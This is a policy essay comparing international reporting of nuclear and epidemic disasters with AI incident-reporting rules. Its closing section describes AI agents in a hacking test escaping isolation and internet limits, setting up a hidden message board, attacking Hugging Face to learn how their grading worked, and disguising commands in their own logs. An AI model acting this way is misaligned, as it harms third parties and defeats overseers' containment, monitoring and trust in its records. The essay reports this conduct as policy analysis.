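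Mayak, a large plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, is in the southern Urals. Masson and colleagues suggest that the release may have happened while a plant was trying to make a powerful cerium source for a physics experiment. Mayak had a contract to supply such a source to a laboratory in Italy.

Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, denied that any of its plants had had an accident. But in November the Russian weather service published measurements showing that in late September, ruthenium-106 at Argayash, a settlement near Mayak, had reached 986 times the previous month's level. Officials then suggested other sources, including a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere, though the IAEA knew of no satellite that fitted this explanation. A Russian institute set up an international commission, which met twice in 2018 without agreeing on where the ruthenium had come from.

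The case against Mayak is strong but circumstantial. Wind calculations can identify a region but not a building, and no independent inspectors have published a full examination of the plant's records for that week. Plant managers may also have hidden the release from Moscow, as subordinates had reason to do in 1986.

If Mayak was the source, Russia may have broken the convention. The convention covers reprocessing plants, and the release certainly crossed borders. Russia could say that the amounts in Europe were harmless and so had no "radiological safety significance" for any other state. This would be a reasonable defence if officials had known from the start that the levels abroad would be so low, but they could hardly have known that on the first day, and the convention covers releases that *could* be significant. French radiation experts estimated that a release of this size in France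 would have required protective measures for several kilometres around the site.

In 1986 the drafters rejected a duty for states to report the protective measures they take at home. That duty would not have helped, because a government that denies an accident will not evacuate anyone or ban local food in response to it.

### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. The defence ministry said that a liquid-fuelled rocket engine had blown up and that nothing harmful had escaped. But the nearby city of Severodvinsk announced a brief rise in radiation, then removed the notice from its website. Two days after the explosion, Rosatom said that five of its staff had died while working on an "isotope power source" for an engine.

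The weather service again revealed more, reporting that radiation in Severodvinsk had briefly risen to between 4 and 16 times the normal level. Later in August it named the substances it had found, including short-lived forms of strontium, barium and lanthanum. These come from a recent chain reaction, not from a power source that runs on the steady decay of radioactive material. In October an American diplomat told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea bed.

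Whether the device was a reactor or an isotope source matters because the convention covers any reactor "wherever located" but covers isotope power sources only in spacecraft. Rosatom's description of the device as an isotope source put the accident outside the treaty, or at least made it doubtful that the treaty applied. Even if the device had been a reactor, Russia would have had to notify other countries only if the release could have been significant abroad. Norway found a trace of radioactive iodine in the following days but could not link it to the explosion, so Russia probably had no duty to notify anyone.

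Russia also belongs to a worldwide network of stations that monitors for nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs the network, recorded the explosion on its seismic and sound sensors. Its Russian radiation stations at Dubna and Kirov then stopped sending data on 10 August, followed by those at Bilibino and Zalesovo on 13 August. The operators reported communication problems, while a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. He was legally correct, because the test-ban treaty has never come into force. At least two of the stations were soon working again and sending the missing data.

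Four failures within five days seem unlikely to have been a coincidence. They also show a weakness in relying on monitoring. Moscow could not interfere with Sweden's instruments in 1986, but the nearest and most useful instruments may be on the territory of the government that has had the accident.

### Ukrainian plants in wartime

Russian troops seized the Chernobyl site on 24 February 2022, the first day of the full-scale invasion. Ukraine's nuclear regulator told the IAEA the same day. In early March the troops also took Zaporizhzhia, the largest nuclear power plant in Europe, and they still held it in spring 2026.

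The convention assigns the duty to report an accident to the state with jurisdiction or control over the facility. Ukraine has legal jurisdiction over the Zaporizhzhia plant, but Russia controls it. On a natural reading, both would have to report an accident there, and each would have a reason to blame the other. Both already send the IAEA reports on the plant, and these reports often conflict.

The IAEA has had staff at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022, and it later sent teams to Ukraine's other nuclear sites. The rest of the world now gets regular reports from outsiders inside a plant, which it did not have in 1986. The agency has published hundreds of updates, including reports of a month in autumn 2025 when Zaporizhzhia had no outside electricity and relied on diesel generators to cool its reactors. But the team at Zaporizhzhia works with the occupiers' permission, and the occupiers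 have at times kept it out of parts of the plant. The agency has also generally avoided saying who carried out an attack.

On 14 February 2025, a drone hit and seriously damaged the steel shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor. IAEA staff at the site heard the explosion, and the agency announced it within hours. Radiation levels outside did not rise, so the convention did not require a notice. Liberatore cites an early estimate of at least €500 million for repairs and says work is needed to restore the shelter fully by 2030.

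Readings from automatic sensors can be hard to verify during a war. When Russian troops moved through the Chernobyl zone in 2022, sensors there showed raised radiation. *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* (Hinderstein, 2026) attributes this to soldiers disturbing contaminated soil, but Wood and colleagues argued in 2023 that disturbed soil could not have produced such large increases. If they are right, something interfered with the readings, and people far away had no independent way to check them.

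### Formal notices and voluntary messages

It is hard to establish whether any government has formally invoked the Notification Convention, because senders don't have to cite it and their messages to the IAEA are confidential. Japan's reports in March 2011 are the most likely example, because the accident met the convention's conditions and Japan used the official channel. None of the Russian cases produced a public notice under article 2. The messages about the Japanese earthquake and most of those about Ukraine were voluntary, since no significant release had happened or was yet likely.

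The Assistance Convention has a clearer record. On 17 June 1997, a technician at the nuclear weapons centre in Sarov, a closed Russian city, received a fatal dose of radiation when a uranium assembly started a chain reaction. Under the convention, Russia asked the IAEA for urgent help in obtaining specialised medicines and diagnostic supplies, and gave the agency information about the accident. The technician died within three days. The five Rosatom staff who died at Nyonoksa in 2019 also came from Sarov, but that time Russia treated the work as a military secret. Russia could gain medical help by reporting the 1997 accident, but in 2019 it mostly had something to lose by disclosing what had happened.

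### Duty or detection?

The four accidents make it possible to compare the legal duty with detection abroad.

| Event | Radiation detected abroad | Legal duty to report | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsk-7, 1993 | No | Probably none | Announced it within a day, with errors |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes, after Japan's report | Yes | Reported it the same day |
| Ruthenium, 2017 | Yes, across Europe | Disputed | Russia denied any accident |
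| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Traces, not linked to it | Probably none | Admitted it in part after two days |

Neither a duty to report nor the likelihood of detection explains all four cases. Russia disclosed the accident at Tomsk-7 although it had no clear duty to do so and had not been caught. In 2017 dozens of countries measured the ruthenium and scientists traced it to a region of Russia, but Russia did not admit to a release. Japan had a duty to report and its accident was certain to be detected, and it would almost certainly have reported the accident even without the treaty.

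The ruthenium case is the most instructive, because the detective work was at least as good as Sweden's in 1986, yet Moscow lost little more than some credibility with scientists by denying the release. Moscow could not have hidden a burning reactor and an empty town for long in 1986, but in 2017 there was no visible wreck and there were no known casualties. European governments had correctly told their citizens that the ruthenium was harmless, so they had little reason to start a serious dispute with Russia.

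In all three Russian cases, the weather service published figures that undercut what the nuclear authorities had said. It had its own instruments and, at least some of the time, permission to release their readings. Foreign laboratories could trace the ruthenium to the Urals, but only a Russian agency could show how much had been in the air at Argayash. A domestic agency is easier to silence than a foreign laboratory, so the weather service may not continue to publish such figures.

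The convention made reporting routine by creating contact points, standard forms and regular exercises. Governments with nothing to hide now send warnings faster than they could have in 1986, and the IAEA can ask every member about an unusual radiation reading without accusing anyone. These gains help least when a government wants to keep an accident secret.

This record also leaves out any accident that no one detected or disclosed, which could include a small release that stayed inside a closed country. Since 1986 no secretive state is known to have had an accident that plainly endangered its neighbours, so the convention is still untested in the situation for which governments wrote it.

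## Do disasters usually make secretive states more open?

The Soviet government had hidden large disasters before Chernobyl. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, and Moscow admitted it only in 1989. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, and no leader admitted this until 1992. Neither disaster made the Soviet Union more open at the time. China became more open for a few months in 2003, after a retired army surgeon exposed its cover-up of the SARS epidemic, but little of this lasted except better systems for reporting disease.

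### Kyshtym, 1957

On 29 September 1957, waste overheated and exploded in an underground tank at Mayak, which made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. The blast threw off a 160-ton concrete lid. Mayak's staff lived in a closed city that appeared on no published map, so foreigners named the disaster after nearby Kyshtym. Kate Brown, in *The Kyshtym Explosion*, puts the release at 20 million curies. About two million of these drifted over farmland, more than 3,000 times the fallout that Russian scientists later mapped at Tomsk-7.

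Farmers in 87 villages were bringing in the harvest. Soldiers in protective suits arrived the next day and told them to bury it, and whole families did so with their bare hands. The authorities evacuated three villages within ten days and others later. Thousands of people therefore knew that something terrible had happened. About 3,000 employees left the plant in the following months, and managers spent 11 million roubles to reassure the rest. Some who had left asked to come back when they saw how empty the shops were outside the closed city.

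Foreigners also knew something about the Kyshtym accident. Thomas Rabl argues on the Environment & Society Portal that the CIA had a clear picture of it by 1960 and kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. The American files support only part of this. In *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a memorandum to the CIA's director, officials advised against publishing an account of the accident because they feared getting "caught in the middle" of the American debate about nuclear safety and waste. But they also called an explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event", although that was what had happened. The CIA's picture was less clear than Rabl thinks, and it kept quiet partly because its officials sincerely doubted that such an explosion was possible.

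Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biochemist, had already published the story in Britain in 1976. According to papers in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, the US Energy Department told a congressman in January 1978 that it could not conceive of a credible accident caused by exploding waste. The papers also record that American officials visiting the Soviet Union showed their hosts a newspaper article about the accident. The hosts replied that they knew nothing of it and dealt only with peaceful power stations. They may have been telling the truth, since the weapons ministry, which ran Mayak, kept its accidents secret from other ministries too.

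Foreign governments put very little pressure on Moscow over Kyshtym. The fallout had landed inside the Soviet Union, so farmers abroad had not lost milk to contamination, and the foreign government that knew most about the accident had its own reasons not to raise it.

The Soviet Union admitted the 1957 explosion in June 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, a deputy minister from the weapons ministry said that it had released two million curies and forced more than 10,000 people to leave, but had caused no casualties. Brown writes that several dozen people were hospitalized with radiation poisoning. TASS said the accident had been kept secret for so long because the plant was military. As the Deseret News noted, TASS included the news in a short report on a debate in the nearby city of Chelyabinsk about building a nuclear power station. Citizens could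 hold such a debate in public only because of glasnost, so in this case the state disclosed the disaster because it had already become more open. Soviet specialists later wrote an account for foreign governments, the IAEA's *Report On a Radiological Accident in the Southern Urals*.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

The anthrax leak is a harder test because Washington did press Moscow about it, publicly and for years. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first report to a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt in October 1979. American analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted messages from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military base called Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city. The Soviet Union, which had signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons,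 said the victims had eaten tainted meat.

The pressure failed partly because nobody could check the Soviet account. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and the 1972 convention did not provide for inspectors. The account was also believable, because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. The United States had also weakened its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain", a charge that turned out to be unsubstantiated.

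Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, was among the doubters. In April 1988, two years after Chernobyl, Soviet scientists presented autopsy data at meetings he had arranged in three American cities. Meselson called their tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible". The meetings were much like the Soviet presentation in Vienna in 1986, with experts, data and questions from foreigners, but this time the main claim, that tainted meat was to blame, was false.

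The Soviet leadership kept up the story deliberately. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published papers collected by an official of the party's Central Committee. They record a high-level discussion in December 1989 that ended with a decision to go on blaming natural causes. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested that the government tell the West it was investigating, and perhaps exchange some information. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the government had said, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the proposal.

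By then a defector, the head of one of the secret institutes, was describing the whole biological weapons programme to the British. In May the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in private, perhaps because their governments also needed Gorbachev's cooperation over the future of Germany. That August Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister who said that Chernobyl had torn the blindfold from his colleagues' eyes, had a reply ready for his American counterpart: "We have no biological weapons." Gorbachev's role before May 1990 is unclear. That month the Politburo member responsible for military industry gave him a misleading summary of the programme.

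Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, told President Bush the truth about the Sverdlovsk outbreak in February 1992 and repeated it in public that May. He had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed that the army and the KGB had lied to him. When an interviewer asked why he had kept quiet, he replied that "nobody asked me about it". Meselson took a team to the city in June 1992. Their study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the base, and that livestock had died further along the same line. The matter was still disputed in Moscow in 1998, when a Russian general told a newspaper that professionals laughed at the story.

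### SARS and a brief Chinese opening

The first cases of SARS, a new and often severe pneumonia, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. The public health expert Yanzhong Huang describes the cover-up in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). On 27 January 2003, health experts sent the province a report marked "top secret", but no official allowed to open it was available for three days. Under the state secrets rules, any outbreak was secret until the health ministry announced it, so doctors and journalists who spoke about one before then risked punishment.

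People in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, heard about a "deadly flu" by text message on 8 February. Three days later officials reported 305 cases and played down the danger, and on 23 February the province stopped the press from covering the outbreak. By March, when a new government was about to take office, the epidemic was spreading widely in Beijing. City officials hid its scale from the party leadership as well as the public.

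In early April the health minister declared that China was safe. Jiang Yanyong, the retired surgeon, e-mailed two television stations to say the minister was lying. Neither used his message, but *Time* magazine published the story on 9 April. Within two weeks the party had removed the minister and the mayor of Beijing. Beijing's official case count rose from 37 to 339, according to PBS NewsHour's *Beijing Mayor Fired Over Handling of SARS* (2003). By the end of May the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials.

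*The Economist* called SARS "China's Chernobyl" in a headline, and for a few weeks the comparison seemed apt. The Chinese government published daily figures and gave foreign health inspectors access. On 2 May it even reported a submarine accident that had killed 70 sailors, much as Moscow had announced the loss of the submarine K-219. That month, in *Don't Hold Your Breath for Openness in China*, Pei (2003) doubted that a Chinese glasnost was breaking out, because the party had just made a propaganda official who had suppressed news of SARS the editor of the country's most liberal newspaper.

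The China Media Project, which follows Chinese journalism, recalls that people talked of a "media spring" in May and June 2003, during the SARS outbreak, and that the bolder newspapers were punished that summer. The police investigated 107 cases of people spreading "rumours" about SARS by phone or online. New regulations required officials to report health emergencies truthfully but gave citizens no right to hear about them.

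The lasting change was in how officials reported disease to one another. During SARS the acting health minister had needed a week to count Beijing's cases, because he had to check with each of the city's 175 hospitals. Afterwards the government built an online system that let hospitals across the country report directly to the national disease control centre. In 2013 *Was SARS fallout a lesson for China in global citizenship?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, cited experts who said the government had learned to meet its international duties. Chinese citizens were less convinced, and many were then mocking official assurances that nearly 6,000 dead pigs in Shanghai's water supply were no threat to health.

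### The health rules and the first weeks of COVID-19

SARS also changed international law. In 2005 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote the International Health Regulations, which had covered only a few named diseases, to cover any event that might spread disease across borders. The new rules are stricter than the Notification Convention in several ways. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing a possible international emergency. WHO may act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries, and a government must answer its questions within 24 hours, whereas the IAEA can only ask. But the notification deadline starts only after officials have assessed the event, so it does little to hurry officials who are slow to assess it, and WHO still cannot send anyone into a country without permission.

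When the next coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, China had both the rules and the equipment. Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, notes that the health ministry had held a national exercise for an imported epidemic in July 2019. That spring the head of the disease control centre, George Gao, had said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again. He learned about the Wuhan outbreak from social media on 30 December. The online system was supposed to alert him directly, but local health officials, who answered to the city and the province, tried to deal with the outbreak themselves. They investigated or punished doctors who passed on warnings.

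The outside world still learned of the outbreak much sooner than in 2003. Wuhan published a notice on 31 December. WHO asked Beijing about it the next day and received details on 3 January, which was later than the rules allow but weeks faster than with SARS. A team in Shanghai soon published the virus's genetic sequence. The most important fact, that people were catching the virus from one another, came out too slowly. Yang thinks officials and experts suppressed information but also misjudged how the virus was spreading, because they focused on the market where many early patients had worked or shopped. Experts from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and cases in Thailand and Japan, helped change their minds in mid-January. Huang, in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, sees the same pattern of cover-up and inaction as in 2003, with local leaders playing a larger part. He had warned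 in 2004 that this was likely to recur without political change.

China has since rewritten its laws again. A revised law on infectious diseases took effect in September 2025 and a new one on health emergencies that November. They forbid officials to conceal outbreaks or interfere with reports, protect people who report in good faith, and allow the strictest measures before anyone has identified the disease. In February 2026 the authorities announced rewards for whoever first reports a major outbreak. Yang expects these changes to help, but notes that the system remains under party leadership and that passing on bad news may still be risky. Nearly all of the changes make it easier for information to reach the government, but few make it easier for citizens or foreigners to learn what the government knows.

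The international rules have also changed only modestly. In June 2024 governments amended the health regulations, adding a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to discuss how countries carry out the rules. The committee cannot rule on whether a country has complied. If a government refuses to cooperate in a serious case, WHO now "should" share what it knows with other countries, rather than "may", as in the 2005 text. The amendments took effect in September 2025, but eleven countries rejected them, including the United States, which had started the process by proposing changes. Seven of them said they needed their parliaments' approval first.

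WHO's members also adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks. It deals mainly with preparation and sharing medical supplies, and relies on the health regulations for alerts about outbreaks. WHO cannot enforce it, the United States stayed out, and negotiators postponed the rules for sharing samples of dangerous viruses. Yang suspects that Beijing timed its new laws to fit the agreement, because its legislature passed the first of them two weeks after negotiators finished the draft. If so, the negotiations influenced what Chinese officials must report at home, but gave outsiders no way to check.

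### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, shortly before the first deaths in Sverdlovsk, a cooling failure partly melted the core of a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Very little radioactivity escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area because officials contradicted one another and newspapers covered the accident heavily. A film about the cover-up of a reactor accident had opened twelve days earlier.

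American officials were not especially candid about Three Mile Island, but they could not stop others from finding out what had happened. Reporters covered the accident from the first day, a presidential commission investigated it, and the State Department sent the regulator's reports to other governments. The power companies set up an institute that inspected all their nuclear plants and compared the results. Opponents could use all of this against nuclear power, and public support for it fell. This openness came from a free press and a Congress that could demand answers, both of which existed before the accident. They made the accident useful to people who wanted safer reactors.

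No treaty followed, only voluntary guidelines that the drafters of the 1986 conventions later drew on. Similarly, the companies' institute became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded after Chernobyl.

### Five conditions for an agreement

People who worry about artificial intelligence often hope for a "warning shot", an event that makes a larger danger plain without being a global catastrophe itself. One comparison of past crises, made with that hope in mind, concludes that such events tend to produce international agreements when five conditions are in place:

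1. An institution already exists that governments trust and that has the experts to draft rules.
2. The cause is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The main governments have political reasons to cooperate.
5. Somebody has already worked out a solution.

Apart from Chernobyl, the comparison's best example is the hole in the ozone layer, which scientists reported in 1985. The United Nations environment agency had already been preparing a treaty, the chemical company DuPont had found profitable substitutes for the gases that did the damage, and the Reagan administration came to support strong controls. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

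The table applies these conditions to the disasters in this section and to Chernobyl. Many of the grades are debatable.

| | Institution | Clear cause | Harm abroad | Politics favourable | Solution ready | New international rules | More openness at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Barely; the IAEA was new | No | No | No | No | None | None until 1989 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Voluntary guidelines | Already open |
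| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No | Disputed | No | No | No | None | None until 1992 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months | Yes, but already under way |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Revised health regulations in two years | For a few months |
| COVID-19, 2019–20 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Amendments and an agreement after four to five years | Mostly better reporting to Beijing |

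The five conditions match the outcomes in the column on international rules fairly well. Chernobyl met all five and produced treaties fastest. After COVID-19, negotiations took years. Governments still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and China and the United States had little wish to cooperate. Fukushima had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan, perhaps because the most obvious gaps in the law had already been filled.

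This evidence is weaker than it looks. With five conditions and half a dozen cases, many other explanations would fit equally well. The comparison also used well-documented, often-cited cases, so it misses disasters that changed nothing and that few remember. Including Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk reduces this bias a little, but even those are known only because someone eventually admitted them.

The fourth condition, favourable politics, is the weakest. In the spring of 1986 Washington and Moscow were accusing each other of hysteria and deceit, and an observer could easily have called the politics hostile. They look favourable now mainly because the treaties followed. The conditions also overlap, since harm that crosses borders gives foreign governments both a motive to cooperate and the measurements that show the cause.

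### Why treaties came more easily than openness

The last column of the table follows a different pattern. SARS met nearly all the conditions, and it led to stronger international rules than Chernobyl did, including a deadline for reporting and a duty to answer questions. Yet the Chinese press had lost its new freedom by the end of summer 2003. A government can accept a treaty like this without giving up much at home, because it promises to inform only other governments or an agency in Geneva or Vienna. Informing its own citizens is riskier, since they may use the facts to ask which officials should lose office.

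Whether the leaders already wanted openness seems to matter more than any of the five conditions. Gorbachev was promoting glasnost before Chernobyl, and the accident gave him an argument for it. Hu Jintao, who had become China's party leader in November 2002, used SARS to dismiss two senior officials and present himself as in touch with the people, but had no comparable plan to loosen control of the press.

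Secrecy about weapons also made a large difference. Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk both happened at military sites, as did the explosion at Nyonoksa in 2019. In 2003, army hospitals in Beijing withheld their SARS figures from the health ministry until mid-April. Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk are therefore imperfect comparisons with Chernobyl, because a civilian power station was easier to talk about. Moscow did announce the accident on the submarine K-219, but American forces were watching. Nobody outside could watch the laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet leaders who accepted missile inspectors in 1987 were still denying the anthrax leak in 1990.

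## What must be reported today when an AI system causes serious harm?

AI has no equivalent of the Notification Convention. If an American AI system damaged hospital computers in Brazil, no such treaty would require the US government to warn Brazil. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but have published very little about how it should work. Laws in Europe and California require AI companies to report some incidents to regulators. The best-known incident so far, in July 2026, fell outside California's law and perhaps Europe's.

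### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an attacker had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an "autonomous AI agent system", meaning software that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks with little human direction. The company's own AI-based security software had detected the intrusion. By then, staff had shut the attacker out, recorded more than 17,000 events and told law enforcement, but they did not know which AI model was responsible.

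The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well several of its models could hack. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its staff began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and connected the agents with the attack the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

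Hugging Face, the victim, therefore went public five days before the company responsible. It knew in detail what the attacking AI system had done, but could not identify who had built it. Sweden had also raised the alarm in 1986, but its scientists could work out within hours where the fallout came from.

Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July security staff responded to an outage the agents had caused, but the leaders of that response did not understand how much the agents were communicating. They fixed some weaknesses and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board. OpenAI has not suggested that anyone at the company was afraid to report bad news, as people at Chernobyl were, and says it is still reviewing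 what went wrong.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. A week later it added that agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Within days of OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes by their own models.

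### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

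OpenAI first said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers, but wrongly assumed that the grading software would check their method. They seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the grading worked.

METR found that agents tampered with the records of their own actions, which is its most troubling finding for anyone who hopes to verify such incidents. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of the commands it ran. The investigators in Vienna in 1986 did not have to consider whether the reactor had altered its own instrument readings. All the cases METR saw were small.

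OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. It also admits that it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Reassuringly, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the removals noted in the report. Still, METR was there by invitation, like the IAEA officials who visited Chernobyl in May 1986.

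The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The investigations would examine whether a company's training methods had encouraged the behaviour and whether its planned remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it would have to come after the first warning.

### Why California's law did not apply

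California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The California Legislature's *SB 53* counts four kinds of incident:

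1. someone steals or alters a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
3. a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

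An analysis for the California State Assembly puts the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about the first three kinds of incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, but the fourth is harder to rule out. Sixteen days after Snow spoke, METR published its evidence that agents had disguised their actions. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI.

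The company could reply that the tampering was too small to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has to make that judgement first, as a government does under the Notification Convention.

Even a valid report would have given the public little information. According to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a developer has to give the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was using the model internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page instructs companies to submit these reports confidentially. But members of the public may also report an incident, and the law protects whistleblowers. Neither the Soviet system nor the 1986 treaty gave worried engineers a similar reporting channel or similar protection.

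OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Fortune (2026) reports that less than a month after the disclosure, OpenAI said an upcoming model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and paused some internal work on it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The lawsuit relies on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices, surrender any profits from them, and pay a $2,500 penalty for each violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the company has made an "extensive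 and transparent effort" to deal with it.

Voluntary disclosure may leave out many incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 of them public. No court has tested this allegation yet, and many of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial. If the figures are right, though, state investigators with the power to demand documents learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did.

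### Europe, New York and China

The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident can be a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break it.

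The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Under the code, OpenAI would have had until about 25 July to report the attack on Hugging Face.

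OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI contrasted it with the "pre-release" model, so the exemption fits that part of the attack poorly. It would be odd if a company had to report harm done by a model it sells but not the same harm done by a stronger model it uses only internally.

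The European system has produced at least one report, which OpenAI filed after its agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its deadline. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. That is fair for odd behaviour that does no serious harm, but the Commission had already published a form for serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filling it in is not an admission of wrongdoing.

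Article 73 of the act sets a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants. The European Commission's draft guidance on that article, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), leaves general-purpose models to article 55. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules on high-risk systems.

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident to a state office after they determine that it has happened, which is less time than California gives them. The governor signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

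China's deadlines are the shortest. Since November 2025, its rules on network security incidents have required operators of critical infrastructure to report larger incidents within one hour, and most other operators to report them to the provincial office of the internet regulator within four hours. The rules were written for network security rather than AI, so they would cover an agent that broke into a company's servers but not a chatbot that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice. Like the disease-reporting system China built after SARS, they get information to the government quickly but give foreigners no right to it.

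Outside the European Union, none of these laws requires one government to warn another. The AI Act comes closest to doing what the Notification Convention does, because an American company that wants to sell its models in Europe has to report directly to the EU, even if the US government objects. This requirement doesn't cover military systems or a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in Europe.

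### A channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials were discussing AI before the September summit. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Reuters early that month that the Chinese side was worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. In the same story, carried by ThePrint, Singer said both governments wanted to be able to manage a crisis that crossed borders.

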